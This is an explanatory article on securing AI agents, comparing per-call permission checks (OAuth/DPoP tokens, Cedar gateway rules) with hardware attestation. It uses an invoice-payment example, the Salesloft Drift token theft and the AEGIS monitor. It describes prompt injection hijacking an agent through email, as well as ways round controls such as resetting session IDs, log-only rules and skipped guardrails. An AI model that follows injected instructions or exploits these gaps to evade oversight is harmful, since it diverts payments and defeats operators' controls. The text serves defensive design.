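# Identity, scope and intent checks versus hardware-rooted trust for AI agents: which attackers each stops

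## What permission checks and hardware roots of trust each prove

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out by calling tools, such as email, a database or a payment service. Companies let agents handle customer records, run code and spend money, often with nobody watching each step. The same mistake that makes a chatbot give a wrong answer can make an agent send a payment to the wrong place.

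Engineers have two broad ways to keep an agent's actions within bounds. One is software that checks each request the agent makes: who is making it, what that party may do, and whether the action fits the task. Much of this work is called "zero trust". *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 reference text from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it by the premise that "trust is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". The other, usually called confidential computing, relies on keys and memory protection built into a processor. These let a remote party confirm what code a machine has loaded, and they keep that code's data from the machine's own administrator.

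### One payment, from email to tool call

An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task, a list of available tools and any material accumulated so far. The model outputs text. If the text is in the form of a tool call, meaning a request to an outside function or service, the program carries it out, adds the result to the accumulated material and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer instead of a tool call.

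The model can act on the bank only by writing requests that ordinary software carries out, so a check can be placed between the request and the action. But the results of earlier calls, including the full text of any email or web page, come back to the model in the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and nothing in the loop itself marks which text is a command and which is only information.

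Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's developer kits above 400 million a month and called the protocol the industry standard. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), makes authorization optional, but implementations that support it over the web should follow a subset of OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets a user or company give a program limited access to a service.

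For example, a company's agent might read supplier emails and have permission to pay invoices of up to $5,000 from one account. A paper supplier emails an invoice for $3,200. The agent reads it, finds the supplier in the company's records and outputs a tool call to pay $3,200 from the operating account to the supplier's account, with the invoice number as the reference. The call must pass three checks before any money moves.

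### The identity check

The identity check takes a credential and returns a name. Most modern credentials rest on digital signatures. A signer holds two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. An algorithm uses the private key and a message to compute a short string, the signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the message. Changing one character of the message makes the test fail, and nobody without the private key can feasibly compute a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with use of the private key signed this exact message, but not that the message is true or wise.

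When the agent starts work, an authorization server issues it an access token, often a signed statement such as "accounts-payable agent, acting for the finance department, may call the payment service until 6 p.m." In the simplest arrangement, this is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without proving control of a key.

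A key-bound token works only if the caller proves that it holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes the most widely applicable method. The agent creates a key pair and, when it asks for a token, attaches a short message signed with the private key. The authorization server ties the new token to the matching public key. The agent then signs a new proof for every request, containing the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if the token changes). The server may also require the proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable number that the server has just supplied. The payment service checks the signature, compares each field with the request, and confirms that the proof's public key is the one tied to the token.

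The fields in that list cover the request's type and address but not its body, which matters a great deal for payments. In the running example, the agent signs something close to "a submission to the bank's payment page at 10:42", while the $3,200 and the payee's account number are in the unsigned body. Encrypting the connection protects those details in transit, and designers can extend the proof to cover more of the request. Without such an extension, the signature ties the caller to the token but not to the payment amount. Fett and colleagues state explicitly that a valid proof alone is not enough to decide access.

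*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people lump together as an agent's identity. The model is the trained weights. The agent proper is the model plus its standing instructions, tools and credentials. The workload is the process now running on a particular machine. Delegated identity is the authority that a person or company has lent the agent, in this case the finance department's. The token in the example mostly carries delegated identity. An attacker's text can change what the agent does without altering any credential, so a check can return the correct name even when the agent is misbehaving.

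According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and others let them inherit an employee's login. If five programs share a key, an identity check can show only that the caller is one of the five.

### The scope check

Once the payment service has a name, the next question is permission. The scope check takes the name, the action, the resource and a set of written rules, and a policy engine returns allow or deny. For the invoice agent the rule might read:

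allow if caller = accounts-payable agent, and action = pay, and source = operating account, and amount ≤ $5,000

The $3,200 payment passes. A payment of $5,001 fails, as does any payment from the payroll account. Passing shows only that the call falls within limits set beforehand. This rule doesn't check the payee, so a $3,200 payment to a stranger also passes. It doesn't keep a running total either, so ten payments of $4,900 would all pass. An administrator who anticipates these cases can add conditions for both.

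A policy engine's denial has no effect unless a component in the path can block the call. NIST therefore divides the work among three components. The policy engine decides, a policy administrator issues the session's credentials and orders the connection opened or closed, and an enforcement point between the caller and the resource carries out the order. NIST compares the space behind an enforcement point to an airport departure area, where everyone has passed security once and staff treat them all as safe from then on. The remedy is to make that space as small as possible by moving the check close to the resource it protects.

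For agents this pushes towards a check at every call. NIST's general text tolerates an evaluation of the requester made "sometime recently" for a given session. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) is stricter. Each call to a downstream agent or tool should use its own narrow token, issued for that hop alone, and the receiving side should test expiry and revocation every time. A long session suits a person at a desk better than it suits software that can make hundreds of calls on the strength of one login. (NIST also has a project on agent identity, which by April 2026 had produced a concept paper.)

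All of this assumes that the call goes through the check. Security engineers call a component that guarantees this a reference monitor. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces NIST's requirement that it be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. For agents, "always invoked" is the hardest requirement to meet, because general-purpose tools give them ways around the check. If the invoice agent can also run shell commands on a machine that stores the bank password, or use a web browser that is logged in to the bank, it can pay without making the call that the policy engine examines.

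The common design puts a proxy between the agent and its tools. SANS, a security training organization, describes one that authenticates and authorizes every action. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* adds that the agent should hold no credentials. Instead, the proxy obtains short-lived ones when a call needs them. An agent that bypassed the proxy would then have no credentials to present to a service such as a bank.

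### The intent check

An action can be within an agent's permissions and still be wrong. The Identity Defined Security Alliance gives the example of an agent that has legitimate access to a database but attempts a destructive operation at odds with its purpose. An intent check is meant to catch such cases. It compares the proposed call with some record of what the user wanted and judges whether the call serves that goal.

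How much judgement an intent check requires depends on how the intent is recorded. *Agent Identity Security*, a guide from the access-control company Permit.io, proposes attaching a structured envelope to every action. In its example, an agent has to prepare a summary of an invoice dispute, and the envelope lists who delegated the task, its purpose, three allowed tools, one document folder, one customer account and an expiry time. If the agent tries to open a payroll folder, the policy engine compares the request with the envelope and denies it, without needing an explanation from the model. This check takes little computation and is predictable, but it is largely a scope check with tighter rules, because the limits are set for the task rather than the agent.

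A payment can satisfy everything in the envelope and still be wrong. Suppose the paper supplier's email adds that its bank details have changed. Paying the new account matches the declared purpose (pay supplier invoices), the allowed tool and the allowed amount, but it is right only if the supplier really moved its account. A person or a second model has to judge that from evidence outside the call. Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a payment serves a task, whereas identity and scope checks, such as verifying a signature or comparing $3,200 with a $5,000 limit, give the same result whoever runs them. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

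### From a key in a chip to a signed report

All three checks are programs running on somebody's computer. In a cloud data centre, a hypervisor divides each physical machine into virtual ones, and it can ordinarily read and rewrite everything in their memory. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on the protection built into AMD's server processors, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out that cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits, which don't reduce the hypervisor's powers. Anyone who controls the hypervisor on the invoice agent's machine could copy the agent's private key out of memory. If the policy engine runs there too, they could also change $5,000 to $50,000.

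A hardware root of trust consists of a secret designed to be unreachable by software and the functions around it. AMD burns secret values into fuses on each chip at the factory. A small separate processor on the chip combines them with the version numbers of the chip's firmware, through a one-way function, to produce a signing key, so a different chip or different firmware produces a different key. AMD's root key signs a key for each product family, which in turn signs a certificate for each chip. This is meant to let anyone with AMD's public root key tell a genuine chip's signature from an imitation, but researchers have extracted the underlying secret from one generation of chips.

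The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an older and more modest device, is a security chip that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them. A TPM does not inspect the computer it sits in. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that another component has to send it measurements (cryptographic hashes of code). This usually happens at start-up. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel before starting that, and each stage stores its result where the next cannot alter it. This produces a trustworthy record of what started, but it does not hide anything from an administrator afterwards.

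A trusted execution environment (TEE) also hides the contents of memory from the host. In AMD's version, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and checks on memory access detect attempts to swap, replay or remap its contents. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs, supplies its disk and network, and can switch it off.

As the virtual machine loads, the secure processor takes its measurement one page of memory at a time:

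new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each step includes the result of the previous one, so changing a single byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final value. The measurement typically covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the start-up options and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover files from a disk attached later, code fetched over the network or anything that changes while the machine runs. It therefore never includes the suppliers' emails, and it includes the $5,000 rule only if the rule is in the image that loads at the start or if measured code compares the rule file with a known hash before using it.

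Running code can then request a report, about a kilobyte long, that the secure processor signs. It contains the measurement, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the code supplies, which can tie the report to a particular exchange. If the code supplies the hash of a public key, the recipient can conclude that the connection using that key ends inside the measured environment. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes supplying a hash of an input and its output together, which ties a specific answer to a specific program.

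Remote attestation is the procedure that lets a remote party rely on such a report. RFC 9334, an informational document by Birkholz and colleagues published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines its standard vocabulary. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result, and the relying party uses the result to decide what to allow. In the running example, the attester is the TEE that contains the invoice agent, and the relying party is the payment service, which can also act as the verifier. If the verifier is separate, the agent can obtain a result in advance and present it like a passport, or the payment service can forward the raw evidence to the verifier, as an employer orders a background check.

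The verifier has three main tests to make.

- Signature. The verifier follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root key. It should keep its own copy of that root, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one, and it should confirm that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's certificate.
- Expected hash. The measurement has to match a reference value that someone computed beforehand from the approved software. That requires a build process which gives identical bytes every time, and a timestamp buried in one file is enough to spoil the match.
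- Freshness. The verifier sends a nonce and looks for it in the signed report. Otherwise a machine's operator could save a good report, load different software and send the old report again. Timestamps are an alternative, but many TEEs have no clock they can rely on.

A careful verifier also rejects reports from machines with debugging switched on or with firmware that has known flaws.

A report that passes shows that a genuine chip, with firmware of a stated version, loaded exactly these bytes, and that the code inside supplied exactly these 64 bytes. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior", since an image with a backdoor can still be measured accurately. A good report also doesn't grant permission. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its own laptops on its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly,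 the payment service may have excellent evidence that an approved invoice agent is running in a TEE, but it still needs to find out whose agent it is and how much that agent may spend.

### Six sources of harm

A threat model specifies which attackers a system must withstand, what they can do, and what its designers assume is safe. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents*, a guide for companies that deploy agents, lists threats by technique: prompt injection, tool poisoning, abuse of privileges, memory poisoning and supply-chain attacks. Sorting threats by who causes the harm and what they can reach is more useful for comparing permission checks with hardware roots of trust.

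1. Someone who writes content the agent reads. This person needs no password, only the address of the invoice mailbox. Text in an email or an attachment makes the model follow the writer's instructions, which is prompt injection. The outcome is a hijacked agent: the genuine agent, with valid credentials, working for somebody else.
2. A credential thief. The thief has copied a token or a key, perhaps from a log file or a supplier's breached system, and calls the payment service from another computer. The agent takes no part and may not even be running.
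3. The operator of the host machine. This is whoever controls the hypervisor or operating system underneath the agent, whether the cloud company, a rogue employee or an intruder with administrator rights. Such a person can read ordinary memory, pause or copy the virtual machine, and control every device it uses.
4. A dishonest provider or peer agent. The party at the other end of the connection misdescribes what it runs. Jin and colleagues study a developer who advertises a guardrail, a filter that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, and then skips it or swaps in a modified version. A company that rents its invoice agent from such a developer would see the same polite replies either way.
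5. Someone with physical access to the hardware. With the running machine in hand and the right equipment, an attacker can tap the wires between processor and memory, disturb the power supply to induce errors, or open the chip's package. In a cloud data centre the host's operator often owns the building as well, but the two powers differ: one takes an administrator's login, the other a person standing at the rack.
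6. The agent itself, erring with no attacker present. It pays the same invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder, or misplaces a decimal point. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues stress, so an agent that handled last month's invoices correctly may still get this one wrong.

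## Stolen access tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 a thief used tokens issued to Drift, an AI chat service sold by the software company Salesloft, to copy customer records from many companies. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, the online database where they keep customer details and support requests. To make that connection, Drift held an OAuth token for each company's Salesforce account. The thief did not trick the chatbot's model or need to talk to it.

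### From a code repository to customer records

The intrusion began months earlier. Salesloft said in a September update, reported by The Hacker News (2025) and other outlets, that someone had access to its GitHub account, where its programmers store code, from March through June. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into the cloud servers that Drift rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens. CyberScoop, a security news site, noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered either system or why the tokens were stored in the AWS environment.

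The theft of Salesforce data ran from as early as August 8 to at least August 18, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thief queried accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, exported them in bulk, and searched the results for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's investigators think collecting these credentials was the main aim. On August 9 the thief also used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

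Google told The Hacker News in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By early September, The Hacker News had counted 22 that had publicly confirmed they were affected. Neither figure is the number of companies that lost data, because the 700 include at least one company, the identity company Okta, that the thief tried and failed to enter, and the 22 leave out any affected company that did not say so publicly.

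Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services to websites, published an unusually exact timeline of its breach. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on August 12 and one second later requested a list of every type of record in it. Over the next few days, the thief counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and looked up Salesforce's limit on requests. On August 17 at 11:11:56, the thief used a new server to start a bulk export of the text of Cloudflare's support cases, without attachments. The export finished three minutes and 22 seconds later. The thief then deleted the export job to hide it, and Cloudflare's staff had to reconstruct the events from the remaining logs.

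Customers sometimes paste secrets into support requests. Cloudflare searched the copied text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which are credentials that let a customer's software control Cloudflare services. It replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token on August 20. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. Cloudflare heard from the two companies on August 23, six days after the export.

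### Why the identity and scope checks passed

Each time the thief connected, Salesforce received a genuine token that had neither expired nor been revoked, so the identity check correctly identified the token as Drift's. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone can copy an API key indefinitely and the copies are cryptographically identical, and the same is true of a bearer token.

The attacker's queries also passed the scope check. Cloudflare doesn't list the permissions it had given Drift, but Salesforce carried out the queries, and Google's investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's platform. So Drift's token probably allowed its holder to read every support case.

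The thief's requests differed from Drift's normal traffic in where they came from: rented servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Okta had configured its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved network addresses, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits that setting with blocking a stolen Drift token. Zscaler, another security company that used Drift, did not stop the attack, according to CyberScoop's comparison of the two.

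From late October 2025, attackers broke into Gainsight, a company that makes software for managing customer relationships, and replayed its tokens against its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that more than 200 organizations had tokens exposed. Okta also used Gainsight, had the same defence in place, and again lost nothing.

Both accounts come from Okta, which sells identity products, but Okta didn't have to invent address restrictions. They work only if the service holding the data offers the setting, which many don't, and the service connecting to it publishes the addresses it uses, as Drift and Gainsight both did. The customer's list of approved addresses also has to be narrow. One of the two addresses from which the thief entered Cloudflare's account belonged to AWS, where Drift ran, so a customer that had approved all of AWS would have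 let the thief in.

### What shorter lifetimes and narrower scopes would have limited

An access token usually expires after a set time. A program can then exchange a refresh token, which lasts longer, for a new access token. The Drift thief stole both kinds of token.

If Cloudflare's Drift token had expired after one hour, with no way to renew it, the intrusion would have ended during the early exploration, because the thief took four and a half days to get from first login to export. But the export itself took less than four minutes. A thief who already knew how Salesforce arranges its records could have finished well within the hour, and this one had a Python program that automated the theft for each target. Expiry protects better against someone who finds an old token in a log file than against someone who uses a token the day it is stolen.

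Refresh tokens weaken the limit further, because whoever can use one can keep getting new access tokens. OAuth partly prevents this by requiring a program that has its own credentials to log in with them before it can refresh. Drift had such credentials, since Cloudflare revoked them in its cleanup, but Larsen and colleagues don't report whether the thief had copied those as well. Cloudflare has since begun replacing the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week. This is much better than leaving them unchanged, though a four-and-a-half-day intrusion can still fit between two replacements.

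Narrower permissions would probably have made more difference. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. That plausibly requires creating a contact record and perhaps looking up the person in the conversation, but it's hard to see why it would require exporting every support case. With a token limited to those two actions, the export would have failed no matter how long the token lasted. The drawback is that someone must work out what the chat service needs and revise the permissions whenever it gains a feature.

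The stolen Drift Email tokens also worked, but their narrow scope gave the thief much less to open. They gave access only to mailboxes that a customer had specifically connected. Elastic, a search software company, found that the breach had exposed one of its email accounts.

### Why a copied token fails when it needs a key

Limits on time and scope reduce what a thief can do with a token, while key binding is meant to make a stolen copy useless. Under DPoP, described earlier, the token contains a hash of the client's public key, and the client signs a new proof for each request with the matching private key.

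If Drift had used DPoP and the thief had copied only the token, the receiving server would have refused any request sent without a proof. The thief could have generated a new key pair and signed a proof with it. That signature would have been valid, but the server also hashes the public key in the proof and compares the result with the hash in the token. The hashes would have differed, so the server would have refused the request. The thief couldn't have changed the hash in a signed token without invalidating the authorization server's signature.

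Third, a thief could capture a proof that Drift signed and send it again. The proof works only for the same type of request to the same address, and Fett and colleagues advise servers to accept it for no more than seconds or minutes. A server can also store each proof's unique identifier and refuse it the second time, but when a service spreads requests over many machines, the machines don't always share the stored identifiers. If they don't, a thief who acts before the proof expires could reuse it, even with a different query, because the proof doesn't cover the body of the request.

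This protection works only if the receiving service enforces it. A server that accepts both kinds of token must reject a key-bound token presented as an ordinary bearer token. Fett and colleagues say that an older server that supports only bearer tokens would most likely ignore the key and let the request through.

The other standard method uses the encrypted connection. TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, normally requires only the server to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the connection's opening exchange with the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, specifies that the authorization server can put a hash of this certificate into the token. The service compares the hash with the certificate on the current connection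 and returns an error if they don't match, so a copied token won't work on a connection that a thief opens with their own certificate.

Mutual TLS needs one signature per connection, while DPoP needs one per request. The TLS connection also protects the whole request, including its body. But mutual TLS is more awkward to deploy, because the server has to ask for a certificate before it receives any token, so its operator must decide in advance which addresses require one. The proof of identity also ends at the first machine that decrypts the connection. In an example from Otsuka and colleagues, an agent's call passes through a gateway to another service, which can't identify the original caller. A gateway can forward DPoP's proof because it is part of the request.

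### A key in a file and a key in a chip

Okta, which sells support for DPoP, argued after the breach that binding tokens to a client prevents this kind of replay. At Drift, that would have depended on where the company kept the private keys. If they had been files in the same AWS environment as the tokens, the thief could have copied both and signed valid proofs from any computer.

One response is to keep credentials away from the agent, as the proxy described earlier does. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar design, the token vault, which either makes the call for the agent or gives it a token that works only for that call. Someone who copies the agent's files gets nothing of lasting use. But the vault still holds a large collection of working credentials, as Drift's store did, and has to be protected.

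A security chip such as a TPM protects a key from being copied by signing without releasing it. When a program needs a signature, it sends the chip a hash of the proof, and the chip returns the signature. The private key never enters the computer's ordinary memory, so a stolen disk, a leaked backup or a copy of the program's files doesn't include it. Hardware security modules do the same for servers in data centres.

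However, the chip signs whatever the client's software sends it. Fett and colleagues warn that an intruder who can run code in the client can obtain new proofs for as long as the client is online, and can use them from the client or from another computer. The chip receives each request as a short hash, which doesn't show that a request for every support case is more suspicious than a request for one visitor's details.

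An intruder can also have the chip sign proofs dated next week, then copy them and use them later on another machine without the key. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and takes them home, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring a nonce, since nobody can sign a number that the server hasn't yet issued. Even without a nonce, the prepared proofs stop working when the access token expires.

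Fett and colleagues describe another attack, on programs running in a web browser, that a nonce doesn't stop. The intruder's code quietly starts a new authorization in the user's name and gets the server to tie the resulting token to a key the intruder created. That token works on the intruder's own computer even after the victim's browser is closed, and the original key may still be safe in its chip. To prevent this, the authorization server needs a way to check which keys belong to the real program. Some systems go further and release credentials only to code that has passed remote attestation.

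### Copying a credential and using it in place

The thief copied access tokens from Drift and used them from outside its systems. Salesloft hasn't explained how the thief obtained the tokens, so it isn't clear whether the thief could only read stored data or could also run programs on Drift's servers.

If the thief could only read data, keys held in hardware would have made the stolen tokens useless, provided that Salesforce required proof of possession of the key. If the thief could run programs on the servers that talked to Salesforce, those programs could have requested signatures from the chip like any other software there. They could also have got past Okta's restriction by sending their queries from Drift's approved addresses.

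Even so, the hardware would have forced a different attack that was riskier for the thief. The thief would have had to keep access to Drift's systems throughout the campaign and send the queries against hundreds of companies through machines that Salesloft could inspect and switch off. Cleanup would also have required removing the intruder from those machines, because an intruder who is still there can use the replacement token, whereas revoking a copied token is enough to end the theft.

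The distinction matters for agents because MCP also relies mainly on OAuth tokens. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to specific hardware and how anyone would enforce that, but they don't yet propose an answer.

Tying the invoice agent's key to a chip would stop someone from copying it and paying themselves from another computer. But using the key on the agent's own machine can be much easier than it would have been with Drift's, because the attacker may not need to run any code there. An email containing a prompt injection can be enough. The agent then prepares the payment to the attacker's account, the chip signs the proof, and the bank receives a valid token from the expected address.

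## Rules checked at every tool call: the Cedar gateway and the AEGIS monitor

An attacker can hijack the invoice agent with an email, without breaking or stealing any key. But to send the payment, the agent still has to make a tool call containing the attacker's account number. Software between the agent and the bank can read that number and refuse the call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that does this with written rules.

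### A gateway that denies by default

Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's family of services for running agents. Its gateway receives an agent's tool calls over MCP and forwards them to the tools. A customer can attach a policy engine to the gateway, which checks each call against the customer's rules before the tool runs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's full release on March 3. Rules can since also use the results of AWS's content filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

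The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* says a company should treat the language model as untrusted. Instructions in the model's prompt can't enforce a limit, because a prompt injection can override them. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable, but they become hard to audit once a company has dozens of tools. A gateway keeps the rules in one place, where the model can't edit them.

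Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for combining them:

1. If any forbid rule matches the call, the answer is deny.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the answer is allow.
3. If nothing matches, the answer is deny.

The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier calls, so evaluation always finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input.

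### Four payments and one rule

For the invoice agent, a rule might read as follows, with the gateway's long identifier shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___pay",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"invoice-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "accounts-payable-agent" &&
  context.input.fromAccount == "operating" &&
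  ["paper-4417", "courier-2093"].contains(context.input.toAccount) &&
  context.input.amount <= 5000
};
```

The top part specifies the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway. The conditions below it check the role in the caller's access token, the source and destination accounts, and the amount. All the conditions must hold.

| Call | Role and source account | Payee on the list | Amount within $5,000 | Decision |
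|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800 to the paper supplier | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| $4,800 to a new account | yes | no | yes | deny |
| $6,000 to the paper supplier | yes | yes | no | deny |
| $6,000 to a new account | yes | no | no | deny |

When a supplier emails to say its bank details have changed, the gateway denies payment to the new account whether or not the change is genuine. Somebody has to check the change before adding the account to the approved list, so a fraudster will next target whoever maintains that list. If that is another agent reading the same mailbox, the rule only adds a step to the attack.

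Cedar returns only allow or deny, so it can't send the doubtful payment to a person for approval. A company has to build that step separately. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends it for financial transactions, outgoing email and database changes. The agent's workflow pauses, sends a request for approval and resumes only after someone responds. Reviewers who see too many requests start approving them without reading them, so the rule should settle as many cases as possible without review.

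The two $6,000 payments fail only because no permit rule matches them. If an administrator later added a second permit rule that let anyone in the finance department pay up to $10,000, and the agent's token also carried the department's name, the payments would pass, because one matching permit is enough. A limit that must hold even if more permit rules are added belongs in a forbid rule ("forbid payments by this agent above $5,000"), which no permit can override.

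### What the guarantee depends on

AWS promises that the same request always gets the same decision. No language model reviewing payments comes with that guarantee. This holds however persuasive the attacker's email was, because the rule doesn't test the email. If a rule uses a content filter, the filter's verdict becomes one of the things the rule tests, and the decision is only as predictable as the filter.

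The gateway also applies a wrong rule the same way every time. AWS's introductory example is meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so the gateway would refuse every refund of exactly $500. A rule can also use the wrong units. If the bank's tool takes amounts in cents, the 5000 in the invoice rule means $50.

AWS provides software that turns rules into mathematical formulas and checks them for mistakes. It can prove that a rule will always match or that it will never match, for example because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. It also compares old and new versions of a rule. In one of AWS's examples, an added condition seems to tighten the rule but allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old version blocked. These checks matter more because customers can describe a rule in English and have a language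 model draft it. However, the software can't catch a consistent rule that differs from what the finance department wanted, such as one where an administrator typed 50000 instead of 5000.

The facts a rule checks must also be true. The role comes from the access token, which the model can't alter, but the account numbers and the amount come from the model's own tool call. That is safe here because the bank acts on the same figures the gateway checks, so an agent that wrote $4,800 to get past the rule would pay $4,800. It is less safe when an input only describes something the tool will act on. AWS's sample rule for bulk discounts requires an order of at least 50 items and reads the quantity from the model's call. A hijacked agent could enter 50 for an order of five, and the rule would allow the discount. The discount tool would have to look up the real order to catch this.

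Customers have to trust AWS to run the gateway faithfully, and they have to trust every administrator who can change its rules. AWS also lets customers put a rule in log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates the rule without enforcing it. This is useful for testing, but an intruder with an administrator's login could use it to stop a rule from being enforced. Cedar also doesn't provide a way to prove to an outsider that the intended check ran.

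Finally, the rules cover only calls that go through the gateway. To close other routes, AWS's service can withhold the bank's credentials from the agent, as the proxy described earlier does. Flaws can also open unplanned routes. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw, now fixed, that let a logged-in user run the tools of a separate AgentCore component while bypassing the model and associated security controls.

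When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny. This reduces wasted attempts, but the protection comes from the rules. AWS argues that a model can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know about, but an attacker's email could supply the tool's name, and the gateway would still deny the call.

### Limits that add up over several calls

Plain Cedar can't cap the total of several payments. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in the summer of 2026 and that AgentCore already supports, adds the record of the agent's earlier calls to the facts a rule can check. A rule can then allow a payment in the morning and deny an identical one in the afternoon because of calls the agent made in between.

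AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that forbids a transfer if the total over five minutes, including that transfer, is 3,000 or more. If three transfers of 1,000 each are requested within five minutes, the first two pass and the third fails. A similar rule could cap the invoice agent's payments at $15,000 a day.

Timing makes such rules easy to get wrong because agents often send several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a case in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers together under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up requests, the third transfer brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway refuses it. Changing one word makes the rule add up completed transfers instead. None has finished when the gateway checks them, so the earlier total is zero each time and all $6,000 goes out.

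Another of AWS's examples allows a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the past hour. This could replace the fixed list of payees, since the agent would have to find the supplier in the company's records before paying it. The rule blocks payments to an account number the model invented, but it may not stop a hijacked agent if the lookup can return the attacker's account. AWS's example uses a tool that fetches any customer's balance, so an attacker who is also a customer could tell the agent to look up the attacker's account and then pay it.

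Dogwood counts within a session, which is a series of calls that share a session ID supplied by the caller. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller, who can start a new session and reset the count. It therefore matters which software creates the ID. For agents hosted on AgentCore, AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes an arrangement in which the company's application sets the ID at the start and AWS carries it from step to step in a signed token that the agent can't alter. An agent running elsewhere may set the ID in its own code, in which case the cap offers little protection against an attacker who can make that agent run commands.

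An application can also weaken a budget unintentionally through how it assigns sessions. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, so if every emailed invoice starts a new conversation, ten malicious invoices are checked against ten separate budgets. Using a fixed session ID for each user avoids this, but AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a maximum window of 24 hours, so a monthly budget needs another mechanism. Rules that depend on earlier calls also can't be analyzed mathematically the way plain Cedar rules can, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

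### AEGIS: watching what the agent's programs do

Some agents do most of their work without calling tools through a gateway. An agent that analyses data on a supercomputer opens files, runs shell commands and starts other programs directly on the machine, usually with all the permissions of the scientist who launched it. If that scientist belongs to three projects, the agent can read the files of all three, even when it is working on only one.

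Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, present AEGIS, a monitor for this setting. It monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. AEGIS uses eBPF, a Linux facility for attaching small programs to kernel events, to record six kinds of system call: opening, reading and writing files, connecting to a network address, sending data, and starting a program.

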